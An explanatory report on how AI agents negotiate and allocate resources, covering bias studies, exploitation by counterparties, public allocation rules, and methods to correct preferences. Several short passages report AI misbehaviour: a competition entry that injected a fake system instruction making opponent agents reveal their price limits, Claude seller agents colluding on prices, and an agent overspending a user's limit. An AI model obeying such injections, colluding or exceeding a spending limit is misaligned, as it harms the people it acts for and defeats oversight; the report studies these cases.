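The largest experiment of this kind varied only the instructions. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Every agent negotiated against every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The 2025 version covers about 120,000 negotiations. The version published in the journal *PNAS* in June 2026 covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where the team did most of the work.

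Agents with warm instructions, which told them to be friendly and show that they understood the other side's needs, reached agreement more often. In the lease and job offer negotiations, this earned them more points overall. But when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at negotiations that ended in a deal, the warm agents had earned fewer points than the cold ones, and the dominant agents had earned more.

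One agent, called The Art of the Deal, had instructions to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it claimed little value, according to the university's press release on GlobeNewswire (2026). Another, Therapist 2.0, had instructions to build rapport above all and then use everything it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well on nearly every measure.

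A buyer should judge an agent by its total savings across all the deals it attempts, including those that fail. Suppose a chain of cafés needs 100 ovens. A tough agent saves $4,000 on each oven but closes only 60 deals, for a total of $240,000. A friendlier agent saves $3,000 on each and closes 90, for a total of $270,000. The tough agent would save more only if it closed at least 68 deals.

Talking openly can also increase the surplus. If the dealer wants a two-year service contract and the café wants 60 days to pay, each concession might cost the side making it $300 and be worth $1,000 to the other. Each side then gains $700 by trading concessions. An agent that argues only about price will miss this gain, and an agent that splits every issue down the middle might miss it too, since it would offer a one-year contract and 30 days to pay.

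These results don't mean that an agent should give away half the surplus. Warmth, as the researchers define it, is a way of negotiating, while inequity aversion is a preference about the outcome. Therapist 2.0 combined a warm manner with a strong interest in its own side's money. The Yale study is evidence against easy concessions, not against politeness, so it doesn't conflict with the competition. Its negotiations were also only about price, where a concession can't uncover a trade that helps both sides.

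Future business is harder to measure. A dealer who feels cheated may deliver late or refuse to sell to the café next time, but no experiment described here followed the same pair of businesses for a year. The competition provides limited evidence, since agents rated their counterparts after each negotiation and gave warm agents better ratings. In a separate part of the study, 259 people completed 1,550 negotiations against the agents, and their ratings correlated moderately with the agents' (0.54). A supplier's staff may well prefer to deal with a warm agent too.

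### When the other side knows the bias

Suppose the café's agent always opens at $14,000 and then proposes to meet in the middle. If the dealer opens at $20,000, the price is $17,000. If the dealer opens at $26,000, the price is $20,000, which is the café's limit, so the café gains nothing from the deal. Up to that limit, each extra dollar in the dealer's opening price earns the dealer 50 cents. Two copies of Opus 4.5 also met in the middle in the version of the bicycle sale that ended at $65, after the seller asked for $75 and the buyer offered $55.

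An agent that tries to be fair about costs is just as easy to fool. If it splits the surplus equally and believes the dealer's claims, a dealer who gives a minimum price of $18,000 instead of the true $14,000 gets $19,000 for the oven. Dealers can also exploit an impatient agent by inventing deadlines, or a cautious one by inventing rival buyers.

A human buyer has habits too, but a dealer learns them slowly, over many deals. If the café's agent runs on a model that anyone can rent, the dealer can rehearse the negotiation against that model a thousand times overnight and find the opening price that works best. What the dealer learns also applies to other cafés that use the same agent.

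More skilled agents can get better deals from weaker ones. In the Yale study, o3 as a seller took 88% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but 68% from another copy of itself. It charged each buyer roughly what that buyer would accept, judging only from the buyer's offers and messages. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, reports a smaller gap in simulated retail negotiations, where buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have in an even match. In one case, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually sold for about $1,000, and the agent bought it for $900. The agent may have treated the usual price as its starting point and the $100 discount as a gain, although it could also have lost track of the limit.

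The problem will remain if both sides get better models. *PieArena* (2026), which compares AI agents with people in business-school negotiation exercises, reports that the leading agents perform at the level of MBA students. A café whose agent reaches that level is still at a disadvantage if the dealer's agent is better.

Some counterparties exploit agents without relying on a bias. One successful entry in the competition, Inject+Voss, sent opponents what looked like an instruction from the system they ran on to list their opening offer, next offer, and best and final offer, with a promise that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. Many agents complied. This is a security weakness rather than an economic bias, because an agent with perfectly calibrated preferences would lose just as much after revealing its limit.

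Newer models are better at recognizing dishonest sources, though not uniformly. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Claude models chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 continued to choose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

Suppliers' agents might also cooperate against the buyer. In the same research, three to eight Claude agents acted as rival sellers with identical costs. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched one another's public prices to the penny even when they had no channel. A purchasing agent that treats the average quote as fair would accept these prices, because all the quotes would be close to the average.

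### Telling a soft heart from a weak hand

A principal who sees that an agent paid $18,500 can't tell whether it favored a fair price, avoided risking the deal, rushed or bargained badly. The remedy depends on the cause. A stronger model may fix a lack of skill but leave a preference unchanged, and correcting the preference may take new instructions, which may not improve the agent's skill.

Researchers could use the oven example to separate these causes. They would first tell the agent that the dealer has already committed to accept any price from $14,000 upwards. This removes both the uncertainty and the fear of refusal, as in a dictator game. If the agent still pays $17,000, it prefers equal shares. If it pays $14,000, the researchers would restore the risk of refusal but tell the agent the chance of refusal at each price. An agent that now offers more than the odds justify is too cautious.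 If it passes both tests and still overpays when it knows nothing about the dealer, the likely cause is poor bargaining.

A tester can check for impatience by varying the cost of another round. An agent that accepts the first tolerable offer when further rounds are free isn't responding to the cost of delay. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which the more patient human buyers got lower prices, which suggests that this habit is worth checking for in agents.

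### Purchasing at large companies

Companies already let software negotiate with suppliers. Vaccaro and colleagues write that in 2022 Walmart began using a platform from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, the shipping company Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone now run AI negotiators at scale and that the resulting terms are binding.

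These accounts show that the practice exists, but they are second-hand and contain little information about its quality. The press release on GlobeNewswire names the same three companies but does not give the prices their agents agreed or the share of negotiations that failed. A system from 2022 would also be a poor guide to agents built on 2026 language models.

A company could measure its agent's performance by randomly assigning similar suppliers to the agent or to its human buyers, then comparing prices, failed renewals and late deliveries over the following year. Judging by price alone would overrate a harsh agent, and judging by the number of signed contracts, which a software vendor might prefer to advertise, would overrate an agent that concedes too much. If the 2% penalty for a weaker agent carried over to supplier contracts, a company that spends $500 million a year through its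 agent would lose $10 million, with no single contract bad enough to attract attention.

The same gap can hurt small suppliers. A farm that sells to a supermarket chain may have the weaker agent, and unlike the chain, it can't make up for one bad contract with thousands of others.

### Rating the three uses

The ratings below are judgements and assume the agent can commit its principal to a deal. The last row describes the checks that would normally apply.

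| Feature | Consumer purchases | Supplier contracts | Pay and legal settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the switching value | Low: most biases move the price a little | Moderate: a small difference can decide which supplier wins | High: the choice is often to accept or refuse one offer |
| Irreversibility | Low: buyers can return many goods | Moderate: the terms bind until renewal | High: a settlement usually ends the claim |
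| Length of horizon | Low: days or weeks | Moderate: often several years | High: starting pay affects later pay |
| Repetition by the same model | High: millions of customers may share an agent | High: one agent handles many suppliers | Moderate now, high if such agents become common |
| Counterparties who can exploit the lean | High: shops can test the popular agents | High: suppliers meet the agent at every renewal | High: employers and insurers negotiate far more often than individuals |
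| Absence of a human check | High: few people review a small purchase | Moderate: staff review large contracts but not every small one | Low while the person still has to sign |

Of the three, consumer purchases pose the least risk to any one person. A bias that adds $3 to the price of a second-hand lamp does the buyer little harm, although across millions of purchases it moves a lot of money to whoever has the better agent. The risk is greater when an agent ignores a spending limit, as in the iPhone case, because a single purchase can then use up a month's rent.

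Negotiation mistakes matter much more for pay. If an agent accepts a starting salary $2,000 too low and the salary then rises 3% a year, the mistake costs about $58,000 in today's money over 30 years at a 3% discount rate. Realtid reports that Anthropic has already asked law firms how an agent should represent someone in matters such as salary offers and customer service disputes. One idea is a signed document, similar to a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

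An agent's attitude to risk can by itself decide the outcome of a legal settlement. Suppose a claimant has a 60% chance of winning $100,000 in court and otherwise gets nothing. The claim is worth $60,000 on average, but an agent with square-root utility would accept anything above $36,000. An insurer that handles thousands of such claims can go by the averages, and if it knows how the agent values risk, it will offer $37,000. The claimant may be right to take the money if losing in court would mean losing their home. But if they have savings and would rather fight, an agent that accepts the offer gives up $23,000 on average to avoid a risk its client was willing to take.

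## Medical care, public benefits and disaster relief

When an agent allocates medical care, public benefits or disaster relief, the reference standard is a public rule, such as a statute, a scoring system or a professional guideline. A retired teacher can choose how much risk to take with her savings, and her agent should follow that choice, but a hospital with one kidney and two patients can't allocate the kidney however it likes. The hospital doesn't own the kidney, and the patients didn't choose the hospital's agent and usually can't go elsewhere. An official who privately prefers equal shares still has to apply the rule, and so does the official's agent.

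### Rules that conflict

Public rules for allocating resources draw on several principles. They may give priority to the sickest patient (need), to whoever would gain most (total benefit), or to the people who are worst off overall, even if others would gain more. They may also use a lottery to give everyone an equal chance.

The right allocation principle depends on the service. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, note that American homeless services put the most vulnerable households first, whereas medical triage often goes by expected improvement. Rules within a service also change over time. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) describes a questionnaire that many providers in Los Angeles use to meet a federal requirement to prioritize by vulnerability. It scores people from 0 to 17, with a score of 8 or higher indicating permanent housing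 with support. White clients tended to score higher than others, and the local housing authority now uses the score to decide eligibility rather than priority. An agent that learned the older practice from its training data would apply a rule the authority has dropped.

Public projects also have official discount rates. As of 2025, the British Treasury used 3.5% a year for most projects, with lower rates for effects more than 30 years away, and 1.5% for effects on health. That year, the US government replaced its 2023 guidance with the earlier 2003 version, under which agencies assess regulations at both 3% and 7%. A model could easily recall the 2% rate from the 2023 guidance, so an agency should look up the current rates and give them to the agent.

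If a flood barrier will prevent $1 million of damage in 30 years, that benefit is worth about $356,000 today at the British rule's 3.5% discount rate and $131,000 at 7%. All 16 models in the patience test by Fish and colleagues had five-year discount rates above 3.5%. At Claude 4.5 Opus's rate, the benefit is worth about $176,000, or about half its value under the British rule. But the models were choosing for a private user and might use a different rate for a government.

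### One hundred treatment courses

Suppose a relief agency has 100 courses of a treatment to allocate between two regions. Each course averts 0.04 deaths on average in region A and 0.01 in region B, where patients reach the clinic later. The table shows the results of different allocation rules.

| Rule | Courses to A / B | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit | 100 / 0 | 4 |
| Equal numbers of courses | 50 / 50 | 2.5 |
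| Equal chances for each patient, with as many patients in A as in B | about 50 / 50 | 2.5 on average |
| Equal numbers of deaths averted | 20 / 80 | 1.6 |
| Priority to the worst-off region, if that is B | 0 / 100 | 1 |

An agent told to treat the regions equally could give each the same number of courses (the second row) or avert the same number of deaths in each (the fourth). Equal courses avert 0.5 deaths in B. Equalizing deaths averted raises that to 0.8, the same as in A, but averts 0.9 fewer deaths overall.

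Now suppose the agent values an allocation at

V = D − w · G

where D is the number of deaths averted, G is the gap between the regions in deaths averted, and w is the weight on that gap. Starting from the 20/80 split, each course moved from B to A averts 0.03 more deaths and widens the gap by 0.05, so it changes V by 0.03 − 0.05w. This is zero when w is 0.6. Below that, every move to A is an improvement, and the agent sends all 100 courses there. Above it, the agent stops at 20.

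An agent with a w of 0.59 therefore averts 4 deaths, and one with a w of 0.61 averts 1.6. Neither agent compromises by splitting the courses evenly. The jump is large because every course in a region does the same amount of good. If the first courses in each region went to the patients who would gain most, the best split would change more gradually with w.

The lower total isn't necessarily wrong. Region B's courses may avert fewer deaths because earlier budgets left it without clinics. An agent with a w of 0.55 would send B nothing this year or next, each time because B lacks clinics. Whether to accept 2.4 more deaths to break that pattern is a political decision that shouldn't be left to a weight nobody chose.

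### Twenty models as planners

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 models as planners in charge of 12 simulated workers, which were smaller language models of very different ability. In each of 63 runs, the planner handed out 50 questions in mathematics or general knowledge, one at a time. If a worker failed, the planner could give the question to another. Each task counted as a benefit to the worker, like an offer of paid work.

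Fairness in this test is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Fairness is 1 if every worker gets the same number of tasks and close to 0 if one worker gets them all. Efficiency is the number of correct answers relative to the cost of producing them, and the overall score is fairness multiplied by efficiency. The table shows seven of the models and three simple rules.

| Planner | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
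|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.637 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.483 | 61.7 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.444 | 46.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Rule: worker with the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: workers with the best record | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
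| Rule: random worker | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models strongly favor total output, even when this causes severe inequality. The models did concentrate the work, since none was as fair as random choice. But they were poor at maximizing output. The most efficient model scored 69.5, compared with 122.2 for the rule that favors workers with the best record, and two simple rules outscored all 20 models. GPT-5 came last on fairness and second to last on efficiency, which looks more like poor planning than a preference for output.

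One likely reason is that several models relied more on the initial ability ratings than on the workers' actual results. Another is that the planner saw only the three most recent turns, while the best two rules used each worker's full record. A planner trying to spread the work could easily have lost track of who had received nothing.

A second experiment provides better evidence of a bias. When the researchers limited answers to one sentence, DeepSeek-V3's fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its efficiency rose. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 changed in the same direction. A benefits office that asks its agent for shorter answers to save money might change who gets help without changing its rules.

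The test is a simulation in which no person gained or lost anything. Receiving a mathematics question is also a weak stand-in for receiving housing or medicine.

### Why planners and players may differ

Surprisingly, these planners let a few workers take most of the tasks, even though most models in the dictator game gave away about half the pot. This may be because a planner keeps nothing for itself, so an unequal result doesn't look selfish, as keeping the money would in the dictator game. The planner's job also resembles an optimization exercise.

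*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) fits this explanation. Unlike people, models that divided goods among others mostly chose allocations in which nobody could gain without someone else losing, even when the payoffs were very unequal. By contrast, Han and colleagues found that models in the recipient's role were stricter than people, even when refugees and relief supplies replaced the pirates and their treasure.

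But the planner role can't be the whole explanation, because the models in Fish and colleagues' work-allocation test were also planners, and nearly all of them favored equal pay. However, equal pay was one of their stated goals, and every worker got a task in each round, so nobody could be left out. With 12 workers and one task at a time, a planner that overlooks a worker leaves that worker with nothing. A benefits office should therefore test its agent with a realistic number of claimants, in a setup where the agent can overlook some of them.

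### Two patients and one kidney

Studies of organ allocation compare models with people more directly, though all the cases are invented. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. When two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. Models and people disagreed more when considerations conflicted. The models put more weight than people did on the years of life a transplant would add, and less on how long a patient had waited.

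Some models chose which patient should get a kidney based on a single fact. People usually preferred younger patients, but might choose an older one if the younger drank heavily and had a history of cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. If a model like the last two allocated every kidney in a country, heavy drinkers might never get one while a lighter drinker was waiting, a policy few people would choose.

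The models also rarely used an option to flip a coin. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested newer models, most of which chose at random between two patients who needed a kidney. One patient had no harmful habits, while the other's past drinking, smoking or drug use may have contributed to the kidney failure. About 68% of people gave the kidney to the first patient. Models with reasoning turned on did so 9% of the time, and those without it 25%.

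The models held the second patient about as responsible for the behavior as people did, averaging 4.43 on a five-point scale against 4.42 for people. But they rated acting on that judgment as more unfair, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9 for people. Not all models agreed. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the first patient, and GPT-5.4 mini picked the second about a fifth of the time.

Hosseini and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier study, found that the wording of the random option did not explain the conflict. They attribute it instead to their cases, in which the two patients were identical except for a habit that did not affect the medical outlook. That may be only part of the explanation, because some of the earlier cases also differed only in drinking, and models still rarely flipped the coin. However, those cases didn't rule out a medical reason to prefer the lighter drinker,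 and the newer models may behave differently.

Whether the models are wrong to choose at random depends on the transplant service's rule. If the service gives equal chances to patients with the same medical outlook, the models follow the rule better than most people do. If it ranks patients by waiting time, a random choice breaks the rule, even if it seems fair.

### Expensive drugs for rare diseases

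Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 invented cases, each with two defensible options that served different ethical values. When one option stood for justice, meaning the fair use of scarce resources, models chose it 57% to 70% of the time. Most of these choices fell under equality, and fewer under need. The paper's subtitle says that models put equal distribution ahead of patient benefit, which can mislead readers about what the models prefer.

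But the study defines equality by asking whether a therapy that costs, for example, $2 million a year is justifiable when it takes up a disproportionate share of the budget. A model might refuse the therapy because the money would save more lives elsewhere, which would be a concern for total benefit rather than equal shares. The lean is also mild in some models, since choosing at random would pick justice half the time.

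Zhao and colleagues also report that the choices depended strongly on who was deciding. In the GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that respected a patient's own wishes were almost six times higher when an individual decided than when a committee did. But the committee cases were also different in kind. Of the 357 responses to cases about justice, 324 involved a committee, so the study can't show how the models would resolve the same dilemma with a different decision-maker. A hospital could test this by changing only the words "allocation committee" in its prompt.

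### Ranking people from real records

The homelessness studies use records of real past cases, so the models' answers didn't affect anyone's housing. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel and colleagues had two small models from 2024 compare households that had sought help in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. The researchers combined the comparisons into a ranking by vulnerability and ran the process twice.

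The two rankings from the same model matched only weakly, from 0.03 to 0.48 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Their match with the city's official scores was between −0.20 and 0.22. The official scores were poor predictors of who received intensive help, except among single adults, and the models generally did no better. The main problem is that the rankings are too unstable for a measure of economic bias to mean much.

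A second test in the same study did find a bias. Eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose which of two households should get a place in longer-term housing. When they saw only predictions of whether each household would become homeless again, seven consistently favored the lower-risk household, contrary to the rule that puts the most vulnerable first. The prompt mentioned household need but didn't state this rule, and all eight models are old, so a current model with clear instructions might do better.

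The same team looked at reliability more closely a year later. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, counted circular judgements, in which a model puts household A before B, B before C, and C before A. No ranking can satisfy all three, so each household's place depends on how the software resolves the contradiction. Their measure of consistency is

ζ = 1 − T / T_max

where T is the number of circular triples and T_max is the largest number possible. For a large group, ζ is about 1 − 4r, where r is the proportion of triples that are circular. If 5% are circular, ζ is about 0.8.

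Among three small models tested on the St. Louis records and on emergency department visits, Llama 3 8B contradicted itself least. Qwen2.5 7B gave the most similar rankings from one run to the next, even though it usually contradicted itself the most. Collecting more comparisons made the rankings more stable but didn't make contradictions rarer, so an agency should check for both stability and contradictions. It should also check the rankings against its own rule, because a model that always puts the least needy household first would pass the other two checks perfectly.

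In emergency triage, a model that avoids extreme ratings may look cautious but can put patients at risk. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) found that language models substantially outperformed older machine-learning methods, but tended to avoid assigning the highest level of urgency and favored some demographic groups. Patients who need the highest level wait longer if they are rated lower. The result doesn't show that the models were risk-averse, since poor calibration would produce the same pattern.

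### When a note arrives later

As a case file grows, an agent's decision can depend on whether it remembers its previous one. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (Gibson, Crosse and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. In one set of invented cases, treatment had an 85% chance of success for the first patient and 82.5% for the second. Success would give either patient about 20 quality-adjusted life years (each equal to one year in full health), so the first patient's expected gain was half a year larger.

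Each model stated how strongly it favored each patient. It then got one more sentence about their backgrounds, such as that the second patient came from a lower-income family. In some runs the model could see its earlier answer, and in others it started afresh. Seeing the earlier answer made a clear difference in 16 of the 32 combinations of model and background. In 11 of those, it moved the model further towards the second patient, and in the other five it had the opposite effect. Most of the five came from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

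A hospital that tested its agent on complete files could therefore miss how the agent treats a patient whose file grows during the day. If income is irrelevant under the rule, leaving it out of the file is safest, unless the agent needs it for something else.

### Prevention or rescue

The tests of patience and loss aversion mostly involved money, so applying their results to saving lives is an inference. Suppose a government can spend the same sum on rescue teams that will save 10 people this year or on flood defences that will save 15 people ten years from now. The defences are the better choice at any discount rate below about 4.1% a year, a range that includes the British rate for health. If the 16 models in the patience test applied their five-year rates to lives, 15 would choose the rescue teams, but they might not apply those rates to lives. Many philosophers argue that a life saved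 later should count as much as one saved now.

Loss aversion would matter most when the money is already committed. Suppose rescue teams would save 10 people and defences would save 15 in the same year, but the budget currently pays for the rescue teams. An agent that counts moving the money to defences as 10 lives lost and 15 gained will refuse if it weights losses more than 1.5 times as heavily as gains (λ > 1.5). The same agent would choose the defences if it were allocating a new budget. Marks and Vollberg's highest estimate of λ for a model was only just above 1.5, so this mistake is possible, though most of the models would probably avoid it.

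Other biases would favor prevention, so we can't assume agents will neglect it. An agent that gives small probabilities too much weight would spend too much on defenses against a rare flood and too little on ambulances. The wording could also matter, because "15 lives saved" and "15 deaths avoided" may suggest different starting points.

### How sensitive each use is

The table applies the six features of a sensitive use to four public jobs. The first five rows assume that the agent makes the decision, and the last covers the checks a public body would normally have. The entries are judgements, since no study cited here followed an agent allocating care, housing or aid to real people.

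| Feature | Triage | Benefits | Disaster relief | Long-term budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the switching value | High: many patients fall between two urgency levels | Moderate: clear rules settle most claims, but some sit at the cutoff | High: a small change in weight can redirect all the supplies | High: the discount rate often decides |
| Irreversibility | High: a delay can kill | Moderate: appeals can restore money, but not a lost home | High: supplies sent elsewhere arrive too late | Moderate: next year's budget can change, but defences take years to build |
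| Length of horizon | Low: minutes or hours | Moderate: months or years | Low for rescue, high for rebuilding | High: decades |
| Repetition by the same model | High: thousands of patients a day | High: one agent may handle a whole country's claims | Moderate: few disasters, but many decisions in each | Low: few decisions, each of them large |
| Counterparties who can exploit the lean | Low: patients can exaggerate, but staff can measure vital signs | Moderate: claimants can learn which answers work | High: local officials can inflate their figures | High: departments can inflate the benefits of their projects |
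| Absence of a human check | Moderate: nurses are present but busy | High if staff review only appeals | High: there is little time to review | Low: elected officials vote on the result |

Disaster relief appears the most sensitive, because a small change in the weight given to equality can flip the allocation, and staff may have no time to question it. Relief agencies can do some of that questioning before a disaster by deciding what "equal" means and how many lives they would give up for it.

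Wrong decisions about public benefits are less dramatic, but a biased agent could do harm there for longer before anyone noticed. People who wrongly lose a benefit often have the least time and money to appeal, so a low number of appeals doesn't show that the agent is applying the rule correctly. An agency would learn more by having staff decide a random sample of claims, including approved ones, without seeing the agent's answer.

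## Correcting the bias and limiting the agent's authority

Suppose tests show that the housing association's agent discounts at 12% a year, while the association borrows at 5%. The association can tell the agent to be more patient, retrain it, use other software to weigh present against future costs and benefits, or let the agent make fewer decisions. The lighter remedies are easy to apply, but they leave the preference inside the model, so a reworded prompt or a new model version can bring the bias back.

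### Instructions and examples

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. In 2024, Ross and colleagues told GPT-4 to be risk-averse, to be loss-averse, to avoid being either, or to seek risk. This barely changed its choices about gains. Telling it not to be risk-averse made it more cautious about losses, not less. Telling it to reason step by step made little difference. One worked example did shift its choices, but when the prompt included one example of a gain and one of a loss, GPT-4 mixed them up and the effect weakened or disappeared.

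GPT-4 is obsolete, and some newer models respond much more strongly than it did. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave six small open models a 13-question test that financial planners use to measure risk tolerance. The lowest possible score is 13, and higher scores mean greater risk tolerance. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | No attitude stated | Told to be cautious | Told to be aggressive |
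|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (raw version) | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 21.5 | 31.4 |

Every model moved in the right direction, but by very different amounts. The same request for caution lowered one score by 11 points and another by 3. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct must have given the most cautious answer to nearly every question, so a client who wanted slightly less risk would have got almost no risk. Wang and colleagues conclude that prompts can change the direction of a model's risk attitude but can't set that attitude to a chosen level, and that examples in the prompt have unstable effects.

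Telling an agent to be cautious sometimes has no effect. In an auction experiment in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), agents told to seek risk set higher reserve prices (the lowest prices at which they would sell), but agents told to avoid risk set about the same prices as agents given no instruction about risk. The paper interprets this as a sign that the agents were already cautious, though they may have ignored the instruction.

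An instruction can also affect decisions it shouldn't. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) instructed models to be risk-averse, giving the example of paying only $4 for a coin toss worth $10 or nothing. The models then bid in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, whatever your attitude to risk. The models already bid too little without the instruction, and it increased their average shortfall by about three quarters. In a matching scheme where honest rankings are always best, the risk-averse instruction roughly quadrupled the error rate. An instruction to seek risk made Claude 3.5 Haiku bid far too much, and even an instruction to be risk-neutral made play somewhat worse.

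*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) offers a possible explanation. It reports that a prompt asking for risk aversion also activates unrelated concepts inside the model, which can distort its economic reasoning.

Prompts that give an agent a number seem to work better than prompts that describe a character trait. In the patience test by Fish and colleagues, newer models nearly always chose correctly when the prompt stated the user's interest rate. An instruction like "discount at 5% a year" specifies how patient the agent should be, which "be patient" leaves it to decide. But the test used short questions that supplied every figure, and a rule in a prompt covers only the trade-offs its writer thought of.

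### Personas

Cook and colleagues gave the models personas to imitate. Each persona was an invented American with an age, a job, a home town and a short biography. In the dictator game, the personas barely affected six of the seven models, but explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers. Gemma 3's offers also changed by about 19 percentage points depending on whether the persona was in the system message, which sets up the model, or in the user's message. In the job search, personas explained at most about 6% of the variation in any model's choices, and only 1% in Gemma 3's.

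A persona can change how a model explains its decision without changing the decision. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant named Kathleen, justified its offer in terms of risks, benefits and professional values, but still gave away 45% of the pot. A manager who read only the explanation might think the persona had worked.

These biographies described ordinary people, so they are a weak test of personas written to be greedy or generous. Han and colleagues tried such personas in their fair-division questions and found mostly small effects, limited to particular types of allocation.

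### Control vectors

A language model turns a prompt into a long list of numbers at each of its layers and computes its answer from these lists. A control vector changes those numbers directly. Cook and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" in one and "a fair and equitable agent" in the other. Subtracting the second prompt's numbers from the first's gives a direction from fairness to self-interest, and using many pairs makes the estimate more reliable. The researchers then multiplied this difference by a chosen strength, s, and added the result at each layer while the model answered a new prompt.

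If a layer had only two numbers, the self-interested prompt might produce (2.0, 5.0) and the fair prompt (1.0, 5.5). The control vector would be the difference, (1.0, −0.5). If a new prompt produced (1.2, 5.4) and s were 2, the model would continue from (3.2, 4.4). A negative s would push it towards fairness instead.

This worked well in the dictator game. A positive strength moved offers towards zero, and a negative one moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3, which otherwise gave nothing, made equal offers when the negative strength was large enough. The researchers had built the vector from the currency-trading version of the game, so its effect carried over from one story to another.

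Patience was harder to control. Cook and colleagues built separate vectors for patience and risk tolerance, because a worker who waits for a better job also takes a risk. In the job search, the risk vector moved Phi 4's estimated discount factor across a wide range, but only up to about 0.85, which is still implausibly impatient for a daily choice. The same vector had no effect on Gemma 3 at any strength. The patience and risk vectors were about equally unreliable. The models may not represent patience as a single direction, or the prompts may have failed to isolate it.

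A vector built from words may also capture how a model describes danger, which may differ from how it chooses between gambles. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compared three ways of finding a vector for risk preference in Gemma 2 9B. One contrasts words about risk with words about safety, and the other two start from the model's choices between gambles.

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates the model's internal numbers into many features, each tending to match one concept. Turning up the feature for risk aversion moved the model from a stock fund towards Treasury bonds more smoothly than changing the prompt did. The prompt described the task as a simulation for a university assignment, so this is only weak evidence of how a model working as a financial adviser would behave.

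All of these methods need access to a model's internal numbers. A firm that runs an open model has that access, but a firm that rents a closed one usually doesn't.

### When one correction moves another preference

A probe is a simple formula that reads a model's internal numbers without changing them. Researchers train it on labelled examples until it can tell, for instance, a risk-averse state from a risk-seeking one. In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* (2025), Leng and Nguyen used a probe to find a single risk direction that correctly ordered models' choices between lotteries.

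They then pushed the models along this direction, which also changed the models' patience. More appetite for risk lowered the discount rate, making the models more patient, and more caution raised it. People tend to show the opposite pattern, with more cautious people being more patient. Offers in the dictator game changed only slightly, and not in every model.

If the association's agent discounts at 6% and takes too many chances with untested contractors, steering it towards caution could also raise its discount rate. A rise to 7.3% would make it refuse the roof repair. Testers should therefore measure the agent's other preferences again after correcting one.

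### Fine-tuning on a stated objective

Fine-tuning changes a model by training it further on a small set of chosen examples. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) first tried prompts that described GPT-4o as either purely self-interested or moral. With both prompts, it still cooperated most of the time, and the payoffs had little effect on its choices. They then fine-tuned two versions of the model on 400 examples each.

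Every training example was a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. A formula determined the right answer, so the researchers needed no human judgements. In one example, both players get 81 points if they cooperate and 38 if they don't, and a player who betrays a cooperator gets 90 and leaves the other with 34. The second player is assumed to cooperate 28% of the time after cooperation and 11% of the time after betrayal. Cooperating first therefore earns an average of 0.28 · 81 + 0.72 · 34, or 47.2 points, and betraying first earns 43.7. The self-interested answer is to cooperate when moving first and betray when moving second. The model trained on both this reasoning and the answer.

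The moral version gave half its weight to self-interest and half to what it would earn if the other player acted the same way. The table compares the targets with the values Lu and colleagues estimated from games the models played afterwards.

| Parameter | GPT-4o before training | Self-interested version (target) | Moral version (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 0.61 | 0.22 (0) | 0.44 (0) |
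| Envy | 0.04 | −0.03 (0) | −0.01 (0) |
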